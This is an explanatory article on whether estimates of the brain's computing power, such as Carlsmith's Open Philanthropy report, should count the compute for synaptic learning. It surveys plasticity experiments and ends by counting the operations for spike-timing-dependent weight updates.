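# Counting the compute cost of synaptic learning in estimates of the brain's computing power

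## What brain compute estimates count, and where learning comes in

Estimates of the brain's computing power give the number of arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain can do. Researchers have produced them since at least the 1980s, mostly to judge when computer hardware would stop being the obstacle to human-level artificial intelligence. The most common method counts the signals that cross the connections between brain cells each second and assigns a number of arithmetic operations to each signal. But the connections also change with experience, and many neuroscientists think these changes are the main way the brain stores what it learns. A computer imitating the brain would have to do arithmetic for these changes too, and most well-known estimates leave it out.

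### Neurons, spikes and operations

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each tip meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very narrow gap.

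Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside the cell, and the difference produces a voltage. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and the voltage jumps for a moment. This jump, called a spike or nerve impulse, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap to the receiving neuron and raise or lower its voltage. If enough increases occur close together, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

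Synapses vary in strength, which neuroscientists often summarise in one number, the synaptic weight. This is how much one arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Estimators usually count the arrival of one spike at one synapse, or a "spike through a synapse". A neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so a single firing produces thousands of these events.

For computers, the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Because the figures are large, people write them in a form like 1e14, which means a 1 followed by 14 zeros. A V100, a graphics chip that sold for around $10,000 in 2020, could do about 1e14 FLOP/s.

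### The baseline calculation

The fullest treatment of the subject is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main approach, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, is to identify the biological mechanisms that matter to the brain's performance on tasks, then budget enough arithmetic to model each of them. On this view, a process inside a cell can be left out unless it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. The resulting budget should be enough, but it may exceed the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but reveals little about how few a cleverer builder could use.

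The calculation uses two biological quantities, the number of synapses and the average rate at which spikes arrive at each one. Most sources put the number of synapses between 1e14 and 1e15, but the evidence on the rate conflicts. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and the experts whom Carlsmith consulted tended to assume averages of 1 to 10. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy, and relies most on the energy calculations in Lennie (2003). Lennie found that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption is chosen to make the energy used per spike low. At 1.8, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings from living brains give higher rates, but electrodes probably pick up the most active cells and miss many quiet ones.

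With one operation per spike, the ends of the range are:

- 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 1e15 FLOP/s

A spike reaching a synapse sets off a lot of chemistry, but the argument for counting it as one operation is that, with learning set aside, only the resulting change in the receiving neuron's voltage matters. That change equals the synapse's weight, so a program can reproduce it by adding the weight to a running total. Artificial neural networks use two operations because they multiply each input by a weight before adding it. A spike either happens or doesn't, so the multiplication would always be by 1 or 0 and the program can skip it. The inputs in an artificial network also resemble firing rates more than single spikes, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so two operations per rate is fewer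 than two per spike. The numbers don't need much precision either. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 levels, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

The calculation assigns no compute to a synapse when no spike is arriving. This greatly lowers the estimate, because a synapse that receives one spike a second is idle nearly all the time, and a simulation that updated every synapse at short, fixed time-steps would need far more compute. Carlsmith adds that this reduction depends on using models in which the synapse's weight stays constant between spikes. A synapse that changes between spikes might need computation then too.

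A single addition leaves out much of what a synapse does. Synapses release their chemicals only with a certain probability, and the effect on the receiving neuron is spread over milliseconds. To leave room for such complications, Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike, which raises the top of the range to 1e17 FLOP/s. This allowance affects how much learning adds to the total, because ten operations per spike for learning would be ten times a signalling allowance of one but only a tenth of an allowance of 100.

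A convenient reference case is 1e14 synapses, one spike per second at each, and one operation per spike, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for signalling. This is in the middle of the one-operation range. It also falls within an estimate based on communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 "traversed edges" per second, where an edge is a link in a network and a traversal is one signal passing along it.

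The reference case covers transmission at synapses and leaves out the work of deciding when each neuron fires, so it is not a best guess for the whole brain. That work can take a lot of compute even though synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one, because a model may have to recompute the state of every neuron each millisecond, whether or not any spikes arrive. By Carlsmith's figures, a very simple rule that takes one operation every 10 milliseconds would need 1e13 FLOP/s across the brain, a tenth of the reference case, while a popular simplified neuron model at 13 operations per millisecond would need about 1e15, ten times the reference case. Overall, Carlsmith judges that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. The reference case is useful as a fixed quantity to compare with the compute needed for learning.

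### The term for learning

Carlsmith's full formula has three terms:

Total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling mechanisms

Standard neuron signalling covers the processes described so far, which are transmission at synapses and the firing decisions of neurons. The third term covers less studied channels, including chemicals that diffuse through the space between cells, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some of these clearly affect behaviour, but Carlsmith's best guess is that these channels add little to the total compute, because compared with spikes they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted, less common, or less clearly involved in performing tasks.

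In the first term, the weights never change. At each synapse, the program looks up the weight and adds it to the receiving neuron's voltage without changing the stored weight. A model of this kind, which signals as the brain does but never alters its weights, is a fixed-weight model. Carlsmith acknowledges this simplification when introducing the second term, noting that the calculation so far has held both the weights and the neurons' firing rules static.

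The second term has to cover the compute for several kinds of plasticity, meaning changes in synapses or neurons that activity causes.

- Short-term synaptic plasticity raises or lowers a weight for a period between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds, as calcium or transmitter builds up or runs down in the synapse.
- Long-term synaptic plasticity changes a weight for longer than that. This is the kind people usually have in mind when they talk about memories stored in synapses.
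- Intrinsic plasticity changes the neuron itself, for instance its firing threshold or its resting voltage, so that the same input produces more spikes or fewer.
- Metaplasticity is a change in plasticity: the same activity comes to alter a synapse in a different way, or by a different amount, than it did before.
- Structural change is the growth and loss of synapses, of the small spines on dendrites where many synapses sit, and occasionally of whole neurons.

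Synapses can change in many ways and for many reasons, including spikes on either side of the synapse, chemicals that signal to whole groups of cells, glial activity, and gene activation. Much of the molecular machinery is hard to observe in a working brain, and Carlsmith names the compute needed for learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

The boundary between the first two terms, signalling and learning, is not perfectly sharp. A network with fixed weights could hold a short-term memory as a self-sustaining pattern of firing, which most people would count as remembering. The signalling term already includes the compute for that firing, so including it under learning would count it twice. The learning term therefore covers only what the signalling term leaves out, mainly the arithmetic of changing the weights and the neurons' firing rules.

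### Which well-known estimates include it

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplies 1e15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synapse operations per second, one of the early estimates based on a synapse count. Merkle checked this against a figure scaled up from the retina and another based on energy. The energy calculation divides 10 watts by the energy needed to move an impulse one millimetre along an axon, which gives at most 2e15 such steps per second. It assigns all 10 watts to moving impulses. The article doesn't mention learning or plasticity.

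Kurzweil's count is similar. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2e16 calculations per second. This total includes nothing for changing synaptic strengths, which the article treats as 1e14 stored values that a machine would need enough memory to hold. The article leaves learning to be done once the hardware exists, and remarks that a human brain spends a couple of decades learning before it is ready for most useful tasks. Kurzweil's 2005 book gives a much larger figure, 1e19 calculations per second, which allows about 1,000 calculations per spike, but Carlsmith reports that the extra calculations are there to capture interactions within dendrites.

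*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. Moravec estimated that a robot vision program doing a similar job would need about 100 instructions to detect each edge or movement. It would have to make a million detections ten times a second, which comes to 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 1e14 instructions per second. This figure leaves out learning, because a finished edge-detection program does not learn and scaling it up doesn't change that. Using the retina also tends to leave learning out, since it is less plastic than the rest of the brain, according to Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*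 (2020).

Unlike Merkle, Moravec considered where the learning would happen. His article counts synapses as memory, at one byte each. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside the robot, would do the learning once and copy the results into every machine. His 1e14 figure therefore covers the compute needed to run a trained brain and excludes the compute needed to train it.

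Sarpeshkar's 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics* is the clear exception. In Carlsmith's account of the calculation, 240 trillion synapses receiving 5 spikes per second give at least 1e15 synaptic events per second, and each event takes at least 50 operations, for a lower bound of about 6e16 FLOP/s. At least 10 of the 50 operations are for learning. Most of the others model the gradual rise and fall of the synapse's effect. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, the neuroscientist explains that a model without this time course would add up arriving spikes wrongly. Carlsmith lists an earlier Sarpeshkar estimate, from 1997, among the plain synapse counts, which don't include learning.

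Most of the well-known estimates therefore implicitly assume that learning takes no compute, and they seldom include an argument for this. Carlsmith observes that the usual method, which counts one operation per spike and nothing else, seems to assume that the compute for learning is negligible. That assumption could be right. The possibilities can be compared using the learning factor, which is the compute of a model that learns divided by the compute of the same model with fixed weights. If learning took 1e12 FLOP/s in the reference case, the factor would be 1.01 and leaving learning out would hardly change the estimate. At 1e14 FLOP/s the factor would be 2, which is well within the existing uncertainty about synapse counts and firing rates. At 1e16 FLOP/s it would be 101, and learning would account for nearly all the compute. The actual factor depends on how many operations it takes to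 compute a change at a synapse and how often that has to happen, neither of which can be determined from a spike count alone.

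## Deciding whether an estimate should include learning

Whether an estimate should include learning depends on what the estimate is for. If the question is whether a computer could recognise faces as well as a person does, the estimate can leave learning out and model a brain that already has the skill. A computer that has to do a person's job for six months needs learning too, because it must pick up the names of new colleagues and the quirks of new software. A copy of a particular person's brain also needs it, because the copy ought to learn and forget what that person would have.

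In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, similarly thinks it reasonable to separate the compute needed to reproduce the behaviour of a static snapshot of the brain from the compute needed to get that system to learn in the way the brain does. The snapshot is a fixed-weight model. Learning in the way the brain does is a stricter standard than learning by any method. A machine might become fluent in Portuguese by a method that no brain uses. That would be enough for someone who only wanted a machine that speaks Portuguese, but it would fail as an emulation, because two methods can reach the same skill through different mistakes and leave different memories behind.

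| Purpose | What the number must include | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Performing a known task for a short time | Signalling, and short-term plasticity if the task relies on it | Long-term changes in synapses and neurons |
| Doing everything a person can do over months | Signalling, and enough learning to gain new skills and memories by any method that works | Biological changes that make no difference to performance |
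| Emulating a particular brain | Signalling, and that brain's own rules of change | Changes too slow to matter before the emulation stops |

Even an emulation can leave out some biological processes if it runs only briefly. Sandberg and Bostrom, in a 2008 report on brain emulation that Carlsmith quotes, estimate that new neurons take more than a week to grow, which is slower than ordinary plasticity. An emulation that runs for a weekend could therefore leave out the growth of new neurons.

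### The argument for including learning

Carlsmith grants that a task such as tying shoes takes little learning once a person knows how, and that many tasks are over before the slower kinds of plasticity have had time to act. An estimate for those tasks alone could leave the slower kinds out. Carlsmith includes learning anyway, on an argument with two premises:

1. The estimate should be enough for any cognitive task that the human brain can perform.
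2. Learning to perform a new task, sometimes over a long time, is itself a task that the brain can perform.

It follows, for Carlsmith, that the estimate has to budget for all forms of learning.

The opening premise is a choice of purpose, so no experiment could refute it. It also takes tasks one at a time, so the estimate doesn't have to cover a "superbrain" that is at its peak in physics and in novel-writing at once. Carlsmith's sample tasks are solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and answering a set of competition mathematics problems within six hours. Although none of these looks like a test of learning, a reviewer who reads the paper on Monday and writes the report on Friday has to remember it in between, and someone stuck on a software problem has to remember which fixes have failed. An estimator who accepted only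 the premise about tasks, and only these examples, would still have to include some way of storing new information.

Whether learning is itself a task depends on how "task" is defined. Carlsmith defines performing a task as producing a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. Learning fits this definition if the input is long enough. For example, the input could be a year of Portuguese lessons and the output a later conversation in Portuguese. This may stretch the everyday sense of "task", in which people learn things so that they can then do tasks, but that seems harmless, because the ability to become competent at something new is a large part of what makes a human brain useful.

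The step to the conclusion is weaker, because it also assumes that signalling can't do the learning by itself. A system with fixed weights can adapt if its ongoing activity carries a record of what has happened so far. Deployed AI models do this when they learn a task from examples in their input. The brain may hold short-term memories this way, but it is much less plausible that it holds a year of language lessons this way, since the pattern of firing would have to survive every distraction and every night's sleep.

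"All forms of learning" also goes further than the premises support. An estimate of the compute that is enough for every task has to cover the effects of learning on performance, but some of the biology may have no such effect. Richards gave Open Philanthropy a possible example. The receiving side of a synapse contains a dense cluster of molecular machinery, which in principle could add many orders of magnitude of compute. Experiments have shown that disturbing the molecules inside synapses alters plasticity, but their main job might be to maintain and control a single synaptic weight, which is difficult for a living cell. A computer can maintain a weight by keeping a number in memory. The premises therefore support including enough compute to reproduce the effects of learning, and the brain's own mechanisms need to be copied only if the goal is to emulate the brain.

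### Experiments that block plasticity

Leaving learning out of an estimate makes sense only if a brain can perform without changing. Neuroscientists can test this, roughly, with drugs that interfere with plasticity and leave signalling mostly alone. The most useful target is the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving side of many synapses. It becomes active only when the transmitter glutamate arrives while the cell's voltage is already raised. The drug AP5 blocks this receptor. In the hippocampus, a structure that spatial memory depends on, AP5 prevents long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses that follows a short burst of rapid stimulation. It has no detectable effect on ordinary transmission there.

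Oxford University Press (2021) describes the classic experiment that Richard Morris and colleagues ran in 1986. Rats swam in a round pool of milky water that hid a platform, and had to learn the platform's position from cues around the edge. After 15 training sessions, the researchers removed the platform and let each rat swim for 60 seconds. The 20 normal rats spent an average of about 35 seconds in the quarter of the pool where the platform had been, compared with the 15 expected from aimless swimming. The 10 rats given the drug AP5 spent about equal time in each quarter, and electrical tests found no long-term potentiation in their hippocampus.

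AP5 did not stop rats from learning to choose between two visible, differently marked platforms, one of which tipped them back into the water. It also did not affect their memory of places they already knew. By varying when the rats got the drug, Morris's group found that they needed working NMDA receptors to acquire a memory but not to store or retrieve it, according to *The 1980s*, a review of the period. A fixed-weight estimate relies on this separation between acquiring a memory and storing or retrieving it.

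Experiments that give animals the drug after they have learned a whole task are more relevant to the estimator's question. *Role of Long-Term Synaptic Modification in Short-Term Memory* (Kesner and Rolls, 2001) reviews several. Caramanos and Shapiro trained rats for 65 days in an eight-arm maze where the same four arms always held a piece of food. To do well, a rat had to avoid the arms that never held food and remember which arms it had already emptied on that visit. With AP5 infused into their brains, the trained rats did both normally through four days of testing. In a new environment, they did very badly at remembering which arms they had visited, and they did not improve with six days of practice.

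Kawabe and colleagues found a less clear-cut result. They injected AP5 into the hippocampus of rats that had already trained for 12 days, and the rats returned more often to maze arms they had already emptied, making more errors at the higher dose. Kesner and Rolls suspect that the injections were large enough to spread into other brain regions. That could be right, but they proposed this explanation after the result was known.

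Later work also weakened the link between NMDA receptors and spatial learning. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* recounts that Bannerman and colleagues, and Saucier and Cain, found that earlier training can make up for the effects of the drug AP5. Rats that had practised drug-free in one water maze could learn a different maze on AP5 almost normally, while rats that had practised a non-spatial task instead still had trouble. The maze-trained rats could do this even when the new maze was in a different laboratory. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition* gives this as one of its reasons for rejecting the view that these receptors are necessary for long-term spatial memory.

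This also complicates the evidence for fixed-weight performance. If rats can learn a new maze with their hippocampal NMDA receptors blocked, then a rat on AP5 still has other forms of plasticity. When such a rat performs a familiar task well, the result shows that the task doesn't need the receptors the drug blocked, but the rat's other synapses may have been changing throughout.

### Drugs that stop memories from lasting

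Anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins, has a delayed effect on memory. In *Induction and requirement of gene expression in the anterior cingulate cortex*, researchers gave mice a foot shock when they entered a dark compartment, then immediately injected some with anisomycin. Two hours later, the treated mice hesitated as long as untreated mice before going back in, but after 24 hours they went in significantly sooner than the untreated mice.

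*Molecular mechanisms for the destabilization and restabilization of reactivated spatial memory* compared anisomycin with AP5 in a water maze. Mice that received anisomycin in the hippocampus half an hour before each day's training learned normally on the first day, did worse than untreated mice on the second, and showed no preference for the correct part of the pool on the third. AP5 impaired performance on both the first and second days. The simplest interpretation is that AP5 prevents some of the changes needed for learning, while anisomycin allows those changes but prevents them from lasting.

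To check whether anisomycin just disables the tissue, *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex* used another drug, muscimol, to shut down part of the motor cortex in monkeys. The monkeys then made more errors in both practised and random sequences, and their reaches fell short of the target. Anisomycin had different effects, which the researchers attributed to a loss of memory.

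The mice given anisomycin presumably relied on changed synapses for their two hours of good memory, so the result doesn't show that a brain with fixed weights could remember for that long. Their brains then failed to preserve the changes. A computer needs almost no computation to preserve a change, since a stored weight stays the same until something overwrites it. A memory's need for new protein is therefore not in itself a reason to add operations to the estimate, although making proteins may also help the brain select which memories to keep, and a model would have to compute any such selection.

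### What H.M. could still do

The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, known as H.M. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on the inner parts of both his temporal lobes to control severe epilepsy, destroying nearly all of the amygdala and part of the hippocampus. Afterwards he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds but could not turn it into lasting memory, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. He couldn't recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that his personality and general knowledge were unimpaired, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72.

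Molaison scored above average on a wide range of mental tasks decades after surgery left him unable to form most new memories of events. That is good evidence that an estimate for familiar tasks can leave out a lot of learning. But he could still learn some things. He eventually learned the layout of his house by walking around it, and over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. Plasticity outside the damaged area presumably made this possible, since a brain with fixed weights would not have improved. In another respect, the surgery did more than fixing weights would, because it removed neurons that signalled as well as learned.

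### Short-term plasticity and working memory

An estimator who leaves out every lasting change still has to decide whether to include short-term plasticity. This is difficult because of working memory, the ability to hold something like a phone number in mind while using it. Neuroscientists have at least two explanations of how the brain does this, and which term of the estimate covers working memory depends on the explanation.

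In the account that Kesner and Rolls favour, neurons hold an item by continuing to fire. The neurons in such a network connect back to one another, and during an earlier period of learning each connection strengthens in proportion to the firing of the neurons at its two ends:

Δw = k × (firing of the sending neuron) × (firing of the receiving neuron)

Here Δw is the change in weight and k sets the speed of learning. Suppose a network has four neurons, and in one pattern neurons 1 and 3 fire while 2 and 4 are silent. The product is zero for any pair that includes a silent neuron, so only the connections between neurons 1 and 3 strengthen. If an input later makes neuron 1 fire, it excites neuron 3, which excites neuron 1 in return, and the two can keep firing after the input ends. Learning has to set up each pattern beforehand, but holding a pattern in mind afterwards changes no weights, so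 it adds nothing to the estimate for signalling.

Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed a different mechanism in 2008. In their theory, the memory is held by calcium that recent spikes leave in a synapse, which makes the next spike more effective. Spikes store the memory, read it out and occasionally refresh it, so the neurons don't have to fire steadily in between. The synaptic weights therefore hold the memory for about a second at a time, and a model with strictly constant weights would lose it as soon as the firing died down.

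Carlsmith also notes this problem, because short-term plasticity is fairly fast and may be involved in working memory, which many tasks require. Some tasks may need longer-lasting changes as well. In *Impaired spatial working memory but spared spatial reference memory*, mice without NMDA receptors in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, learned a fixed location normally but had trouble keeping track of places within a trial. Kesner and Rolls restrict their claim to tasks with a small, familiar set of things to remember, and expect new learning when the place to remember is new on each trial.

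It seems safest to include short-term plasticity whatever the estimate is for. The estimate is supposed to provide enough compute, and if Mongillo and colleagues are right, leaving out short-term plasticity could cause failures on tasks that last only a few seconds. It doesn't matter much whether its compute is counted under signalling or learning, as long as it is counted exactly once.

### How long a fixed-weight brain would last

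Nobody has frozen every synapse in an animal, so the evidence has to come from partial cases, which don't give a single cut-off. In an experiment reviewed by Kesner and Rolls, Tonkiss and Rawlins trained rats to alternate between the two arms of a T-shaped maze with a delay of 1 to 2 seconds. Rats given the drug AP5 did this very well, apart from a mild deficit on the first day, but failed to learn the task when the delay was lengthened to 20 seconds. Steele and Morris hid a platform in one of nine places each day. Rats on AP5 coped with 15 seconds between trials but did worse after gaps of 20 minutes or two hours. In *Object-in-Place Associative Recognition Memory Depends on Glutamate Receptor Neurotransmission*, animals that received AP5 before learning which object was where remembered it normally after 5 minutes but poorly after an hour.

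Kesner and Rolls think that the change of schedule matters more than the length of the delay, because the animals have to learn the new timing. They cite work by Kesner, unpublished at the time, in which rats trained with a 30-minute delay could still remember across it on another NMDA blocker. This is hard to explain if steady firing held the memory, since Kesner and Rolls say that neurons can realistically sustain such firing for seconds to minutes, and that a distraction is likely to knock the network into another pattern. A memory that lasts half an hour probably left a trace in synapses that the drug didn't affect.

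When a fixed-weight brain would fail therefore depends on what the task requires it to remember. If the task requires recalling a recent event after a distraction, a reasonable guess is that the brain would fail within a minute or so. That is close to the 30 seconds for H.M., who still had plasticity elsewhere in his brain. A fixed-weight brain would therefore struggle with the one-hour software problem. It could go on far longer with tasks that depend only on old knowledge and on what is in front of the person, such as reading aloud.

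Notes would help a reviewer with fixed weights, who could write down comments on a paper and reread them on Friday. Similarly, *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. got spoken instructions every time he did the mirror drawing, so he never had to remember what the task was. Note-taking would break down over months, because the notes would grow faster than anyone could reread them. Notes are also a poor substitute for skills such as speaking a language, even if they include a written grammar.

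### Whether a trained brain could run on less

The brain's compute could also be lower than the signalling estimate, which has so far served as a floor to which learning might add. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone raises the possibility that the brain has so many neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to reach a good solution while learning. Once it has learned, much less compute might be enough to approximate what it does. He also suggests that learning online, from experience as it arrives, might be the hard part that requires so many neurons. Neuroscientists often treat populations of neurons as redundant representations of a few higher-level variables, which fits the idea that less compute might be enough after learning.

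If this is right, a spike count already includes a lot of compute that is needed only for learning, because it counts neurons that a finished skill could do without. Suppose that a skill, once learned, could run on a tenth of the synapses in the reference case. Performing it would take 1e13 FLOP/s instead of 1e14. If learning also doubled the compute of the full-size model, to 2e14 FLOP/s, that model would need 20 times as much compute as the smallest model that could perform the skill. The learning factor would still be 2, because it compares two models of the same size.

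The saving would not help someone who needs a machine that does everything a person can do over months. People keep learning, and nobody could say in advance which spare neurons the next skill will need. Even for fixed skills, the saving may not apply to every task. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to the greatest possible efficiency while using most of its resources. An estimate of the compute sufficient for any task would have to cover those tasks.

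The smaller program also has to be found, and the only way to find it might be to train the large network first. In that case the large network's compute is still needed, though a forecaster who adds training as a separate item should avoid counting it twice. No one knows how much smaller the finished program could be, and Marblestone doesn't base his own estimate on it. His best guess, in Open Philanthropy's notes, is 10 to 100 operations per spike through a synapse, which is 10 to 100 times the reference case.

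## The cost of one weight update under spike-timing and related rules

An estimate that includes learning needs a count of the operations required to change one synapse, which depends on the learning rule. Models with spiking neurons usually use spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the order and spacing of spikes in the sending and receiving neurons. A well-written STDP program needs one or two operations at a synapse each time one of its two neurons fires, about as many as the reference case allows for the spike itself. Rules that fit more of the evidence need between two and about thirty operations.

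### The experiments behind STDP

In 1997, Henry Markram and colleagues reported that the timing of single spikes could determine whether a synapse between two neurons in a slice of rat cortex became stronger or weaker. The synapse strengthened when its input arrived 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fired and weakened when the input arrived 10 milliseconds after. At 100 milliseconds in either direction, it did not change. *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (Bi and Poo, 1998) reported the effect at intervals in between.

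Bi and Poo used neurons from the hippocampi of rat embryos, grown in a dish for 8 to 14 days. They made the sending neuron fire 60 times, once a second. Where the synapse was too weak to make the receiving neuron fire, they injected current into that neuron to make it fire at a chosen moment before or after each input. When the receiving neuron had fired within 15 milliseconds after the input, the synapses were 48% stronger on average 20 to 30 minutes after the pairings, across 14 connections. When it had fired 3 to 30 milliseconds before the input, they were 18% weaker, across 12 connections. Both effects shrank quickly as the gap grew, and there was almost no change beyond 20 milliseconds in either direction. The NMDA blocker AP5 prevented both effects.

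A 48% rise spread evenly over 60 pairings is less than 1% per pairing, so learning needs more numerical precision than signalling does. An 8-bit weight has 256 levels, so a 1% change to a weight in the middle of the range is about one level, and a 1% change to a much weaker one would be lost in rounding. A program could instead store the weights in 16 bits, or round up or down at random so that the changes are correct on average. Using 16 bits leaves the number of operations the same, though each one needs slightly more hardware.

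### Turning the rule into a program

Sjöström and Gerstner (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, give the formula that modellers usually fit to such data. For one spike in each neuron, separated by s milliseconds, the change in weight is:

- Δw = A₊ × exp(−s/τ₊) if the receiving neuron fires after the sending neuron
- Δw = −A₋ × exp(−s/τ₋) if the receiving neuron fires before the sending neuron

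A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change in each direction. The time constants τ₊ and τ₋, both around 10 milliseconds, set how fast the change shrinks as the gap between spikes grows. A gap of 10 milliseconds then gives 37% of the largest change, 20 milliseconds gives 14%, and 50 milliseconds gives less than 1%.

Almost every program that implements the spike-timing rule keeps a number called a trace for each neuron, which jumps by a fixed amount when the neuron fires and then decays exponentially. When the receiving neuron fires, the program reads the sending neuron's trace and raises the weight in proportion to it. When the sending neuron fires, the program reads the receiving neuron's trace and lowers the weight. This gives the same answer as storing the time of every recent spike and computing an exponential for each pair of spikes from connected neurons, but with less computation. If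 a neuron fired once, 10 milliseconds ago, its trace is exactly the exponential in the formula. If it fired several times, its trace is the sum of the exponentials, because each of them shrinks by the same proportion every millisecond.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.5, the largest change in either direction is 0.01, and traces jump by 1 and decay with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The sending neuron fires at time 0. When the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds later, the sender's trace has fallen to 0.37, so the weight rises by 0.0037. When the sending neuron fires again at 30 milliseconds, the receiver's trace has fallen to 0.14, so the weight drops by 0.0014, to 0.5023.

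This version counts every pair of spikes. Some modellers count only the most recent spike on each side by setting the trace to 1 at each spike instead of adding 1. This saves one addition per neuron but doesn't change the computation at the synapses.

### Counting the operations

Under STDP, a weight needs to change only when one of the two neurons it connects fires (*Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*). If an update event is any occasion on which the rule has to compute something at a synapse, STDP therefore has two kinds, one when the sending neuron fires and one when the receiving neuron fires. In the table, x is the sending neuron's trace, y is the receiving neuron's trace and w is the weight. x jumps by A₊ and y by A₋, so the traces already include the size of the weight change, which saves a multiplication at each synapse.

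| Step | Sending neuron fires | Receiving neuron fires | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the firing neuron's trace | x ← x × decay + A₊ | y ← y × decay + A₋ | 2 FLOPs | Once per neuron |
| Change the weight | w ← w − y | w ← w + x | 1 FLOP | At every synapse |
| Keep the weight within limits | If w is below 0, set it to 0 | If w is above the maximum, set it to the maximum | 1 comparison | At every synapse |

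Each time a neuron fires, the program carries out the steps under "Sending neuron fires" for the synapses on its axon and those under "Receiving neuron fires" for the synapses on its dendrites. A neuron with 1,000 synapses of each kind would need 4 FLOPs for its traces, 2,000 for its weights, and 2,000 comparisons. The work on the traces is negligible here because so many synapses share it.

Comparing a weight with its limit takes less computation than an addition. Paul Christiano made this point to Carlsmith about the ReLU, a function in artificial neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, as the lower limit on a weight does. Some modellers avoid fixed limits by shrinking the changes as the weight approaches its maximum or zero. Strengthening then gives a new weight of w + (maximum − w) × x, which takes 3 FLOPs, and weakening gives w − w × y, which takes 2.

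Traces decay between spikes, which complicates the count. When a neuron fires, the program needs up-to-date traces for all the neurons on the other side of its synapses, most of which have been silent for some time. The obvious solution is to multiply every trace by a constant slightly below 1 each millisecond. With 1e11 neurons, that takes 1e14 FLOP/s for each kind of trace, as much as the whole reference case. This is a large addition unless the model already uses 13 operations per neuron per millisecond for firing decisions.

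The program can avoid nearly all of this decay work. Traces with the same time constant all shrink in the same proportion, so it can leave the stored values alone and keep one decay factor for the whole network. To read a trace, it multiplies the stored value by the current factor, and to record a new spike, it adds the jump divided by that factor. It has to rescale the stored values every half-second or so before they get too large, but this takes almost no compute. Reading a trace this way adds one multiplication at each synapse, so the total is 2 FLOPs and a comparison. Pair STDP therefore takes 1 to 2 FLOPs per synapse per update event, depending on how the program handles decay.

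### What an exponential costs

Published counts can be much higher. In *ITP-STDP*, which presents a design for a learning chip, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count one exponential, one multiplication and one addition for each conventional STDP update. Computers calculate an exponential using several simpler operations. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich assumed ten per exponential in a comparison of neuron models that Carlsmith relies on. At that rate, the update takes 12 FLOPs, or 13 after adding the change to the weight.

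Xia and colleagues' count differs from the figure of 1 to 2 FLOPs because they count the arithmetic for a single update that starts from the time between two spikes, which requires an exponential at every synapse. With traces, many synapses share one decay factor, and if the simulation uses fixed time steps, the program can compute that factor once at the start. An exponential at every synapse becomes hard to avoid only when synapses have different time constants.

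Even then, a lookup table can replace it. If the simulation measures time in whole milliseconds and the effect is negligible after 50, the table needs only 50 entries. *An Inference and Learning Engine for Spiking Neural Networks in Computational RAM* (2020) describes a design that does this. A lookup takes no floating-point operations, but it requires a memory access, which on real hardware can be slower than the arithmetic it replaces. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory is adequate, so the lookup adds nothing to them.

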